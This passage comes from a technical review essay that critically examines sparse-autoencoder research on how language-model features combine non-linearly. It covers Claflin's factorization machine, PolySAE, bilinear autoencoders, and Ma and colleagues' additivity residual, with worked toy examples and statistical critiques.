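The 41% still has to be explained. We can confirm from the published parameter counts that the linear part is a full second decoder. A map from 50,000 features to 3,200 dimensions has 160 million weights, or 32.3% of the system's 496 million, and Claflin gives the same share for the parts that combine features. (The embeddings add another 15 million, or 3%, which matches the share given for the non-linear part, although the paper also puts that part at 1.1 million.) If both decoders take the same 1,024 features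 as input, together they can't represent anything that a single decoder couldn't.

Two decoders may still learn faster than one. The training method, Adam, moves each weight by a similar amount per step whether its gradient is large or small. Both decoders receive the same gradient, so their sum moves about twice as far per step as a single decoder would. Claflin trained the joint system on 5 million tokens, a short enough run for a dictionary of this size that faster learning could produce a large lead. A fair comparison would use an SAE with two decoders and no products. The linear part may also have had an advantage if it received more than the top 1,024 features. But Claflin mentions that the sparsity limit also made the factorization machine more stable, which suggests that it received the same limited set.

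### Two groups of features

Joint training also changed the features. In the ordinary SAE, the squared lengths of the features' weight vectors cluster around 0.4. In the jointly trained system, they form two groups, one around 0.37 and one around 0.05. Claflin takes this as direct evidence that the network separates concepts from their combinations, with the features that have short vectors specialising in combination.

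The evidence for specialisation is how each feature's total weight divides between the SAE's own decoder and the two parts of the factorization machine:

| Share of a feature's weight | Short features | Longer features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE decoder | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| Linear part | 33.1% | 29.0% |
| Non-linear part | 49.7% | 42.3% |

These are shares of a total, so a feature with less weight in the SAE decoder automatically has a larger share everywhere else. Suppose two features both have a weight of 1 in the factorization machine, and weights of 0.2 and 0.4 in the SAE decoder. Their decoder shares are then 17% and 29%, very close to the reported values, even though their weights in the factorization machine are equal. The ratio of linear to non-linear weight is also nearly the same in the two groups (0.67 and 0.69), so the short features don't have a notably larger proportion of that weight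 in products.

Claflin also reports a correlation of −0.987 between a feature's squared length and its share in the factorization machine. The correlation with its share in the SAE decoder is +0.987, which follows from the first because the two shares always add up to 100%.

The two groups could come from having two decoders, even without products. Only the sum $d_i + w_i$ affects the linear reconstruction, so training can put most of a feature's direction in either decoder. A feature with a short $d_i$ may have most of its direction in $w_i$. The two groups would then result from how the system is built, and we would learn little about the language model from them. The two-decoder SAE without products would test this too, since it should show the same two groups if this explanation is right.

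### The formality and emotion test

Claflin tested whether the units affect the model's behaviour by intervening on them, using the version trained in sequence. Another language model, Gemini, wrote texts for four conditions: formal and emotional, formal and neutral, informal and emotional, and informal and neutral. Feature 21607 best distinguished the texts by emotion, and feature 21781 by formality. Among the 7,500 units of the second SAE, unit 4022 differed most clearly between the four conditions ($F = 26.72$, $p = 2.85 \times 10^{-9}$).

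The $F$ statistic compares differences between groups with the variation within them, and $p$ is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference. A high $F$ across four conditions does not require an interaction, because the activation of a unit that only added formality and emotion would also differ between the conditions.

Claflin then clamped unit 4022 to multiples of its normal activation, from −4 to 4, and measured how the model's scores changed for four sets of words:

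| | Low emotion | High emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | perhaps, therefore, consequently | profoundly, devastated, extraordinary |
| Casual | yeah, basically, whatever | totally, literally, absolutely |

Formality and emotion interacted in the analysis ($F = 5.06$, $p = 0.027$), and Claflin interprets this as the unit combining the two features non-linearly.

But the interaction is between two properties of the output words. To show that two features combine, an experimenter would have to switch the features themselves on and off. Suppose an ordinary SAE feature for teenage slang raises the scores of "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" by 1 and has no effect on the other words. The interaction across the four sets is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, although there is only one feature and the decoder just adds it. The actual result looks similar, because it came from the casual, emotional words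 moving in the opposite direction to the rest.

The controls only partly answer this objection. Changing the linear weights produced no interaction across the word sets, and neither did clamping unit 1113, which is active but doesn't distinguish the four conditions. This suggests that not every intervention would produce the effect. But Claflin doesn't report clamping a range of ordinary SAE features, and some probably favour one of the four word sets, as the slang feature does.

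The statistical evidence is also weak. The paper gives $p$ values for three clamping levels (0.0273, 0.0257 and 0.0397), and none is below 0.017, the threshold under a standard correction for three tests. If Claflin had run the clamping test on all 7,500 units, about 200 would have reached 0.027 by chance. The risk of a chance result is lower here because Claflin chose unit 4022 based on its activations, not its effect on the words. But the paper gives detailed clamping results for only two units, so we can't tell how unusual the effect is.

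The effect was also very small. The paper lists interaction sizes of 0.0007, 0.0001 and 0.0004 for the three levels. If these are in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, even the largest would change the odds of a word by less than 0.1%. The extreme settings were also unrealistic, since a TopK unit would not normally take a negative value.

A more direct test would switch the emotion and formality features on and off in all four combinations, calculate the interaction $I$ for a fixed set of output words, and then repeat this with unit 4022 held constant. If the unit carries the interaction, $I$ should shrink. A clear interaction in the first run alone would not show that the unit is responsible, because the layers after layer 16 can produce an interaction from purely additive changes, as the theorem of Ma and colleagues implies.

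### Units without a readable meaning

Researchers usually find out what an SAE feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most. This failed for the second SAE because the top examples were words like "that" and punctuation such as a closing bracket, with no pattern Claflin could interpret.

Claflin argues that this shows a limit of the usual method, since a unit that represents a relationship may not have a typical word that activates it. That is possible, but units that represent nothing in particular would give the same result. The clamping experiment is the main evidence that these units do something specific, but it is too weak to show which explanation is right.

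Another possible explanation is that tokens with unusually strong activations dominate the top examples of many units, whatever features are involved. If every feature on a token fires twice as strongly, all the products become four times as large. Each unit also takes a weighted sum over 31,125 pairs when 250 features are active, so a high value may come from thousands of small products rather than one important pair. Claflin similarly notes that the non-linear part mixes pairs, triples and larger groups of features in the same few numbers. To test these explanations, one could divide each unit's value by the overall strength of the token's activations, or list the pairs that contribute most to that value.

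The experiments also work only at the level of the SAE's features, and none measures or changes a neuron. Claflin suggests that a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about their relationship, such as "fashionable", instead of storing two unrelated concepts to save space. In the preprint, Claflin concluded that neurons with several meanings may encode relationships between concepts, but changed "neurons" to "features" in that sentence for the published version.

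## Adding products of features to the decoder

Claflin used products of features to correct the reconstruction of an ordinary SAE. PolySAE (Koromilas and colleagues) puts the products in the decoder itself, with no second autoencoder. An ordinary encoder finds the active features, and the decoder adds one vector for each feature, one for each pair and one for each triple. The combination unit is the product $z_i z_j$ of two activations, so we already know which features it depends on.

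### Linear, pairwise and triple terms

The encoder keeps the 64 strongest of 16,384 features. The decoder gives each feature an embedding $u_i$, adds the embeddings up in proportion to the activations, and uses the total $q$ three times:

$$q = \sum_i z_i\, u_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b + C_1\, q + \lambda_2\, C_2\, q_R^2 + \lambda_3\, C_3\, q_R^3$$

Here $q_R$ is the first $R$ entries of $q$, and the powers apply to each entry separately. The matrices $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ turn the results into vectors in the residual stream. The numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are also learned. For GPT-2 Small, $q$ has 768 entries, the same as the dimension of the residual stream, and $R$ is 64. For the other three models, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, $R$ is 128.

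The embeddings are the rows of a matrix $U$. After each training step, a correction keeps the columns of $U$ perpendicular and of length 1, so that no two entries of $q$ measure the same thing.

To find the vector for a single pair, we can multiply out the square:

$$q_R^2 = \sum_i z_i^2\, (u_i \odot u_i) + 2 \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, (u_i \odot u_j)$$

where each embedding is also cut to its first $R$ entries. The pair $(i, j)$ therefore adds $z_i z_j$ times the vector

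$$t_{ij} = 2 \lambda_2\, C_2\, (u_i \odot u_j)$$

The first sum in the expansion contains the squares of single features. A factorization machine subtracts these squares, but PolySAE keeps them, so a feature that fires alone also contributes a squared and a cubed term. Some of the effect of the non-linear terms may therefore come from single features whose direction changes with how strongly they fire.

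The toy example from the first section shows how this works with just two features. Star at 2 and coffee at 1 should together add 0.5 to the third coordinate, and either one alone should add nothing. Suppose first that $R$ is 1, both embeddings are 1, and the decoder adds $q^2/8$ to the third coordinate. Then suppose that $R$ is 2, star has the embedding (1, 1), coffee has (1, −1), and the decoder adds $(q_1^2 - q_2^2)/16$. (Both columns should have length 1, but $C_2$ can absorb the difference.)

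| Active features | Wanted | Rank one | Rank two |
|---|---|---|---|
| star at 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| coffee at 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| both | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

The interaction is right in both cases, since 1.125 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.5. But with rank one, each feature also adds a squared term of its own, which the linear term can cancel only at one strength. With rank two, these unwanted squares cancel, because $(z_1 + z_2)^2 - (z_1 - z_2)^2 = 4 z_1 z_2$.

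A clean product therefore uses two entries of $q_R$, so 64 entries can keep at most 32 pairs fully separate. The dictionary has 134 million pairs, so nearly all must share entries. Koromilas and colleagues consider this an advantage because it favours a few reusable patterns over arbitrary pairings.

### The products depend only on the linear sum

In all four models, $q$ has as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, which makes $C_1$ a square matrix. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Let $y = C_1 q$ be the linear part of the reconstruction. Unless $C_1$ happens to be singular, we can turn this around:

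$$q = C_1^{-1}\, y$$

The pairwise and triple terms are functions of $q$, so they are also functions of $y$. PolySAE is therefore equivalent to an ordinary SAE with a fixed polynomial applied to its output. The added terms depend only on the linear sum, regardless of which features produced it.

For a single feature, the same algebra gives $u_i = C_1^{-1} d_i$, where $d_i$ is its ordinary decoder direction. Two features with the same direction must therefore interact with every other feature in the same way. In Claflin's factorization machine, training could set each feature's embedding independently of its direction. PolySAE also has far fewer weights for modeling interactions. On GPT-2 Small, it has about 3% more parameters than an ordinary SAE, but most of the extra parameters are in $C_1$, which can't represent anything an ordinary decoder couldn't. $C_2$ and $C_3$ together have 98,304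 parameters, or 0.4% of the ordinary SAE's total.

The toy example also had two other features, with directions (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). Suppose both fire at strength 1, while star and coffee are inactive. The linear sum is (−0.6, −0.6, 1.6). If the rank-two decoder reads the first two coordinates of this sum as before, then $q_1 = -1.2$ and $q_2 = 0$, and it adds 1.44/16 = 0.09 to the third coordinate. This is the correction for star and coffee, though neither is active. Different readings could avoid the problem in a toy example this small, but 16,384 features in 768 dimensions can't all avoid interfering with each other.

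Products can distinguish the company's name from a mere co-occurrence of star and coffee only if the feature activations already differ between the two cases, because PolySAE's decoder receives nothing else. If star is at 2 and coffee at 1 in both cases, and the other features are the same too, the decoder adds the same vector both times.

### Reconstruction did not improve

PolySAE becomes an ordinary SAE when $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are zero, so with ideal training its reconstruction error would be no higher. Koromilas and colleagues compared the two in twelve cases, using four models and three kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK (which shares the limit on active features across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka. PolySAE's error was higher in seven cases, the same to two decimal places in two, and lower in three, all of them Matryoshka SAEs. For the TopK SAE on GPT-2 Small, PolySAE raised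 the error from 0.52 to 0.55.

The ranks made no clear difference. The team trained versions for GPT-2 Small with every combination of five ranks for the pairwise term and five for the triple term. When both ranks were equal, the errors were:

| Rank of both terms | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The paper concludes that a rank of 64 is enough. But a decoder of rank 512 can represent everything a decoder of rank 64 can, so its higher error must come from training. One of the 25 combinations reached 0.79, and none did as well as the ordinary SAE's 0.52. With this much variation from training, we can't tell from the grid how many products the model's activations contain, or whether they contain any.

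The extra cost is modest. On GPT-2 Small, training took 108 minutes instead of 90 and used 10% more GPU memory.

### Better probing scores

The main positive result is that PolySAE's features are better at predicting labels. The test uses six classification data sets, with tasks such as recognising the language of a speech or the topic of a news story. For each task, a simple classifier predicts the label from a single feature, the one whose average activation differs most between the classes. The score is F1, which combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

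Averaged over all twelve cases, PolySAE scored about 8 points higher. Koromilas and colleagues also report how much both kinds of SAE gain when the classifier may use five features instead of one. Combining their figures gives PolySAE's advantage in each model:

| Model | Advantage with one feature | Advantage with five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 points | 9.0 points |
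| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3 points | 0.3 points |

On Gemma, the largest of the four models, the advantage almost disappears with five features. The PolySAE paper suggests that the method concentrates information into fewer features. This explanation fits the results for GPT-2 Small and Gemma but not those for the two Pythia models.

Such comparisons depend on the baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the apparent advantage of SAE probes in one line of work shrank once researchers added a stronger probe on the model's own activations. The 8-point difference here is between two SAEs, so it shows that one dictionary is better than the other for this purpose, but not whether either is better than using no dictionary.

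It's also unclear what the products contribute. The classifier's input contains only the feature activations $z$, not their products, so any benefit must come from the encoder learning different features when trained with a polynomial decoder. The products may cause this difference, if they make it unnecessary for features to represent every compound separately. But PolySAE also trains its linear decoder differently, as the product of $C_1$ and a matrix with perpendicular columns. This doesn't change what the linear part can represent, but it could well change which features the encoder learns. I wouldn't credit the products without a comparison to the same system trained with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ fixed at zero.

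A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares the whole distribution of a feature's activations in one class with the distribution in the other. It was roughly 2 to 10 times larger for PolySAE, but it depends on the scale of the activations. If a feature is always 1 in one class and 0 in the other, the distance is 1, and doubling every activation makes it 2 without separating the classes any better. The result is therefore only meaningful if both dictionaries' activations are on the same scale.

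### Interaction strength and co-occurrence

To check that the products don't merely reflect which features are active together, Koromilas and colleagues measured each pair's strength by the length of its vector, leaving out the factor of 2. They compared this with how often the two features are active on the same token, using a million documents and the 10,000 most active features of the GPT-2 Small dictionary, which form about 50 million pairs.

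The strength of PolySAE's interactions had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two features co-occur. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of the two activations, used in place of interaction strength, had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. The paper concludes that PolySAE's interactions reflect composition rather than frequency.

The first half of this seems right, at least for frequency in the plain sense. But the comparison with 0.82 is unfair. Covariance measures how two activations vary together on a set of texts, and co-occurrence counts how often both are non-zero on the same texts, so they are almost bound to agree. The strength of a PolySAE pair is a property of the decoder's weights, so a fairer baseline would also use weights, such as the inner product of the two features' decoder directions in the ordinary SAE.

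Nor does a low correlation show what the strengths do reflect. Random numbers would have a correlation near zero as well.

The authors are particularly interested in pairs of features that interact strongly but rarely fire together, which they say often correspond to meaningful compositions. Training provides the least evidence about these pairs. If two features never fire together, training never tests their vector $t_{ij}$, but the pair still has one because the shared embeddings assign a vector to every pair. That vector's length could be a side effect of fitting other pairs.

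### Pairs that a language model judged

The paper's examples are appealing. Besides the features for star and coffee on "Starbucks", features for surgery and transgender topics fire together on "gender reassignment surgery", and features for "business" and "man" combine on "businessman". The ordinary SAE's features in the same places are often vaguer. On "Starbucks", for instance, it has a feature for companies like Apple and Google.

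The triples are less convincing. One combines features for "-ing", the stock market and investing on the name "Investing.com", and another combines features for the army, Israel and "IDF" on the word "IDF". In each case the third feature already covers the word, so the example doesn't need a product. The "IDF" feature also shows that PolySAE still learns dedicated features for compounds, which the products were supposed to make unnecessary.

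To go beyond selected examples, Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini received the words that most activate each feature and sentences in which both features fire. It rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each sentence matched the composite concept that the two features imply. Of the pairs scored, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9.

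We can't interpret the 12% without knowing how other pairs would score, and the description of the test gives no baseline of random pairs. This gap is serious with this prompt because every sentence comes from a place where both features fire, so a sentence about drinking coffee under the stars could also match "star and coffee" very well. The right comparison would be pairs that fire together just as often but interact weakly. If 12% of those also scored above 0.9, we could conclude from the score only that the features have readable meanings.

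### Steering with two directions

The last test changes the model's behaviour. For each of 324 combinations (27 compound concepts with 12 prompts each), Koromilas and colleagues added the decoder directions of two features, $d_i + d_j$, to the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small while the model continued the prompt. They did the same with directions from an ordinary SAE. With PolySAE's directions, the model ranked the target an average of 41.5 places higher among the roughly 50,000 tokens it can choose from.

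In one example, the features are about Canada and oil, and the prompt calls for a controversial cross-border project. Steering with PolySAE's directions gives the target answer, the Keystone XL pipeline. Steering with the ordinary SAE's directions gives the Trans Mountain pipeline, which is also a controversial Canadian oil pipeline. Without steering, the answer is a trade agreement. The targets are not always clear-cut, either. The pair "shooting" and "focus" has the target "product" for one prompt and "magazine" for another.

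This experiment adds $d_i + d_j$, a plain sum that any SAE could supply, and doesn't use the pair vector $t_{ij}$, so it doesn't test the learned interactions. If adding Canada and oil makes GPT-2 output "Keystone", later layers may have combined the two, which would be evidence for the second of the three claims in the first section. But one of the directions may have been enough by itself. Distinguishing these explanations would require adding each direction alone.

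The result does suggest that PolySAE's individual directions are better for steering, but this conclusion depends on their length, since a longer vector has a larger effect. The appendix lists eight examples in which steering with the ordinary SAE left the continuation unchanged. This could mean that its directions were poor, or that they were too short to change the model's most likely next token. A direct test of an interaction would add $t_{ij}$ by itself and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length.

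### Multiplying readings of the raw activation

Bilinear autoencoders form products before finding any features. In the version of Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each unit takes two readings of the activation and multiplies them:

$$f_j = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

If $l_j$ is the star direction and $r_j$ is the coffee direction, the unit gives 2 on the toy activation (2, 1, 0.5) and 0 when only one of the two features is present. This is close to a product of features, but the readings have no threshold. When the two other toy features fire at strength 1, both readings are −0.6, and the unit gives 0.36 with neither star nor coffee present. Koromilas and colleagues see this as the main difference from PolySAE, which multiplies sparse features. The difference is smaller than it looks, because PolySAE's products depend only on the linear sum.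 PolySAE therefore multiplies readings of an SAE's linear approximation to the activation instead of readings of the activation itself.

The two also rebuild different things. A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products $x_a x_b$ of two entries of the activation, which has about a million cells when $x$ has 1,024 entries. Training never has to write this table out. Each unit adds $f_j$ times its own table of products $l_j \otimes r_j$, and the squared error works out to

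$$\sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, (l_i \cdot l_j)(r_i \cdot r_j) - 2 \sum_j f_j^2 + \lVert x \rVert^4$$

which needs only the units' values and the inner products of their weights. Because $x$ and $-x$ have the same table, the autoencoder can't distinguish an activation from its opposite.

Dooms and Gauderis trained their bilinear autoencoders, with 16,384 units, on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They compared the reconstruction with that of a TopK SAE with 50 active features. For small errors, an error in $x$ becomes about twice as large in the table of products, so they say the SAE's error should be doubled for a fair comparison. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders often reconstructed better. But they weren't limited to 50 active units, because their sparsity comes from a penalty that makes each unit's large values rare without setting the rest to zero. When Dooms and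 Gauderis tried a TopK limit, they needed more than 500 active units for competitive results.

The main purpose is to find concepts that fill a plane or a curved surface instead of a single line. The first digits of years, for example, lie on a rough circle. Dooms and Gauderis looked at about 50 groups of units that work together, and roughly half showed some non-linear structure. They say they picked the best pictures, but they also show four units they did not select this way. One of these is something like a combination unit, since it fires most strongly on a comma followed by "and". Another responds both to words like "global" and to words like "believe", probably only because the two groups share space.

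### Combining squares in groups

The successor, by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, comes closer to a second layer. It has 16,384 simple units, each of which squares one reading of the activation, and 8,192 composite units, each of which is a weighted sum of a few of these squares:

$$z_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, (w_j \cdot x)^2$$

Only 0.1% of the weights $C_{ij}$ are non-zero, an average of about 16 per composite unit. On Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), the composite units gave a lower reconstruction error than single squares, and removing the limit on the weights lowered the error further.

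By the measure used here, a sum of two squares need not detect two properties together, although Dooms and colleagues describe it that way. If one reading is star and the other is coffee, the interaction is $(z_1^2 + z_2^2) - z_1^2 - z_2^2 + 0 = 0$. Star at 2 alone gives 4, while star and coffee at 1 each give only 2. A single threshold unit has the same flaw. A genuine product needs a positive and a negative square, as in the rank-two PolySAE example. Finding out whether a composite unit combines two features therefore requires looking at its weights and readings, which is at least possible without running the model.

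Individual units also aren't very stable. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, matched units agreed by 15–50%, although the autoencoders as a whole agreed by more than 90% when their sparsity was similar. They conclude that it may be better to ask which decomposition is interpretable than which is true. This matters for tracing a particular unit to neurons, because another training run could produce a different unit. They leave it to future work to ablate the units and see what changes in the model.

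### Products in other places

A product can also go into the encoder. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each feature's activation is $\sqrt{p\,q}$, where $p$ and $q$ are two ordinary readings after a ReLU. Readings of 2 and 0 give 0, while 0.7 and 0.7 give 0.7, so the activation is a soft AND. Pairing each of 8 readings with each of 8 others gives 64 features from 16 readings. The decoder is still a plain sum, but each product has its own direction, unlike PolySAE's pairs. However, a reading such as "star" adds nothing to the reconstruction unless one of its partners is active.

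Another option is to change which features are likely to fire together, while leaving the encoder's readings and the decoder as they are. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) does this for images by adding a term $\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top M z$ to the penalty on a set of activations. A negative entry in $M$ lowers the penalty when two features are active together, and a positive entry raises it. This influences which features the system picks, but the reconstructed image is still their sum.

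Much of this work builds on an older idea, the tensor product representation, which Koromilas and colleagues cite as a motivation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this representation pairs a filler with a role, such as the number 3 with the role of numerator, and stores a table of every entry of one's vector multiplied by every entry of the other's. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that neural networks represent structure as sums of such tables.

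PolySAE keeps only a small part of this. Its pair vector depends on $u_i \odot u_j$, which is the same in either order, so a product of "3" and "4" can't show which is the numerator. The dictionary would need separate features for "3 as numerator" and "3 as denominator", and those features would already combine the number with its role.

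## Measuring how far feature effects depart from a sum

In their steering test, Koromilas and colleagues never tried each direction alone. In a much fuller experiment, Ma and colleagues switched 16 features on and off in hundreds of combinations and checked how well the sum of the separate effects predicts what the model does.

### Keeping some features and removing others

The experiment starts from one prompt, one layer and one token. Ma and colleagues take the 16 most active features there, each of which contributes $z_i d_i$ to the activation. For any subset $S$ of the 16, they keep the contributions in $S$, subtract the others and run the remaining layers. The response is

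$$g(S) = F\Big(h_0 + \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i\Big)$$

Here $F$ is everything computed after the edit, including the final measurement, which is usually the difference between the model's scores (logits) for a right and a wrong next word. The vector $h_0$ is what remains of the activation after subtracting all 16 contributions, so it includes the weaker features and the reconstruction error. It stays the same whichever of the 16 features are kept, and keeping all of them gives back the original activation exactly.

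The 16 features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues draw 384 of them at random, keeping each feature with probability one half, and measure the response to each. They use 256 responses to fit two models and the other 128 to test them. The first-order model has a constant and one term per feature, 17 numbers in all. The pairwise model adds a term for each of the 120 pairs.

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variance in the response that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained:

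$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\text{mean squared error of the best order-}r\text{ model}}{\text{variance of } g(S)}$$

$\text{SAR}_1$ is the part that separate effects miss. The pairwise share, $(\text{SAR}_1 - \text{SAR}_2)/\text{SAR}_1$, is how much of that part the pairs recover.

### What a small residual can hide

Suppose there are only two features, star and coffee, and the four responses are 0, 1, 1 and 4:

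| Features kept | Response | Best sum of separate effects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| star | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| coffee | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| both | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The responses have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25. Adding star raises the response by 1 without coffee and by 3 with it, so its average effect is 2. Coffee's average effect is also 2. The best sum misses every response by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 and $\text{SAR}_1 = 0.25/2.25 = 0.11$. Adding a pair term removes all of this error, so the pairwise share is 100%.

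The interaction $I$ is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, half of the full response, even though the sum explains 89% of the variance. So the interaction can be large even when the residual looks small.

The neuron ReLU(star + coffee − 2) from the first section is an even clearer case. Its responses are 0, 0, 0 and 1, a perfect AND, but its $\text{SAR}_1$ is only 0.33. If 14 other features each add 1 to the response independently, they contribute 3.5 to the variance and lower $\text{SAR}_1$ to 0.017. So even when the residual is only 2%, two of the 16 features can form a perfect AND.

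The residual also doesn't depend on the sign of the interaction. An OR, which needs only one of the two features, has responses 0, 1, 1 and 1. Its interaction is −1 instead of the AND's +1, but its $\text{SAR}_1$ is 0.33 too. We would expect a combination unit to respond like an AND, whereas an OR suggests that the two features are interchangeable.

The sign is lost because SAR adds up squares. Ma and colleagues prove that, with this way of drawing subsets,

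$$\text{SAR}_1 - \text{SAR}_2 = \frac{1}{16\,V} \sum_{i<j} \bar{I}_{ij}^{\,2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the response and $\bar{I}_{ij}$ is the interaction of features $i$ and $j$, averaged over all subsets of the other features. In the example, this gives 4/(16 × 2.25) = 0.11 again. To find ANDs, one has to look at the individual $\bar{I}_{ij}$, which the pairwise model estimates. Even these can miss something, because an interaction of +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half averages to zero. It then counts as an interaction among three or more features.

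### Most of the response is a sum

The main experiments use Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, at one fairly late layer each, and six behaviours. The models have to repeat a name, make a verb agree with its subject, choose a pronoun in a biography, recall a fact, work out who receives something in a sentence (indirect object identification, or IOI), and judge which of two numbers is greater. The median $\text{SAR}_1$ over 1,000 prompts was small in every case:

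| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Factual recall | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| IOI | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Greater than | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

The separate effects therefore explain between 92% and 98.5% of the variance. To check the method, Ma and colleagues also measured a linear function of the edited activation. Its residual should be zero, and it never exceeded $2 \times 10^{-13}$.

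Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Average rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets held out from fitting, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Pairs also help in picking the best combination of features. The subset with the highest predicted response fell short of the best subset by 2.7% of the available range with the first-order model and by 0.5% with pairs. In every setting, 120 randomly chosen triples did worse than the 120 pairs, so the benefit did not come merely from having more terms.

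The pairs probably explain more than the reported shares, which were mostly between 60% and 90%. Fitting 137 numbers to 256 observations leaves a lot of estimation error. By the usual formula for least squares, the error on new subsets should be about 2.2 times the best possible. The formula also predicts that going from 160 to 256 fitting subsets would cut the pairwise model's error by a factor of 3.3, and the actual factor was 3.4. So the true $\text{SAR}_2$ is probably about half the reported value.

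### Are SAE features special?

If the rest of the model is almost linear in the tested range, any way of splitting the activation into parts would give small residuals, whether or not the parts came from the SAE. To test for this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that have the same sum and span the same space.

With three contributions $a$, $b$ and $c$, for example, one such rotation gives

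$$-\tfrac{1}{3}a + \tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{2}{3}c, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}a - \tfrac{1}{3}b + \tfrac{2}{3}c, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{2}{3}b - \tfrac{1}{3}c$$

These add up to $a + b + c$. Keeping all or none of them gives the same activation as before, but removing one changes all three features.

The original SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.0218 for the original features and 0.1196 for the rotated ones. The medians were close in two settings, IOI in Gemma (0.0213 against 0.0240) and the greater-than task in Mistral (0.0646 against 0.0656). On the greater-than task in Mistral, the original features had the lower residual on only 54% of the prompts.

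The original and rotated tests produce activations with the same average and the same spread in every direction, because a rotation preserves lengths and the subsets are drawn independently. Larger changes to the activation therefore can't explain the extra interaction under rotation. However, the tests give individual features different values. In the original test, each feature is either absent or at its normal strength. Under a random rotation of 16 features, each feature's strength roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, in units of its normal strength, so about a third of the values are negative or above normal. The SAE never produces a negative activation, so some of the extra interaction may come from putting the model in states it doesn't normally reach. A fairer control might use other mixtures that keep every feature between zero and its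 normal strength.

### Steering with features in different layers

The residual was much larger when Ma and colleagues added features to the model than when they removed features that were already active. They tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and measured the share of correct answers.

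| | First-order model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 0.642 | 0.389 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.587 | 0.779 |

Here the sum of separate effects explains only about a third of the variance. The exact figure is uncertain because a smaller run with 384 combinations gave a residual of 0.78 for 16 features. The improvement from pairs also varies by subject. Rank fidelity fell from 0.506 to 0.416 in law, where pairs did worst, and fell slightly in mathematics, economics and engineering.

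Part of the interaction may come from grading each answer as right or wrong. Suppose the right answer scores 1 point below the leading wrong one, and steering either of two features raises the right answer's score by 0.6. Steering one feature leaves the model's answer wrong, but steering both raises the score by 1.2 and makes it right. The effects on the score add, so the interaction in this example comes only from the grading.

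The 16 features were also added at 16 different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30, so the interactions in this experiment can't come from a missing product term in one layer's decoder.

### Joint effects that later layers create

The same is true of the main experiments, though less obviously. The edited activation is by construction $h_0$ plus a sum of fixed vectors, so by the theorem from the first section, any interaction must come from what happens after the edit. An interaction can therefore appear even if the decoder is linear and the layer stores nothing about the pair.

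Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for such interactions. Their subject is activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output on another prompt. Applied to two SAE features with contributions $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the same calculation gives

$$I = \delta_i^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_j$$

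where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of everything downstream, averaged over the region between the four tested activations. (This requires the downstream function to be smooth.) Everything specific to the pair is in the two contributions, and the rest is the curvature of the later layers. If both contributions are small and we halve them, the interaction falls to a quarter, while the separate effects fall only to about half. This fits a result of Ma and colleagues, who found smaller residuals in eight of nine settings when they removed only half of each contribution.

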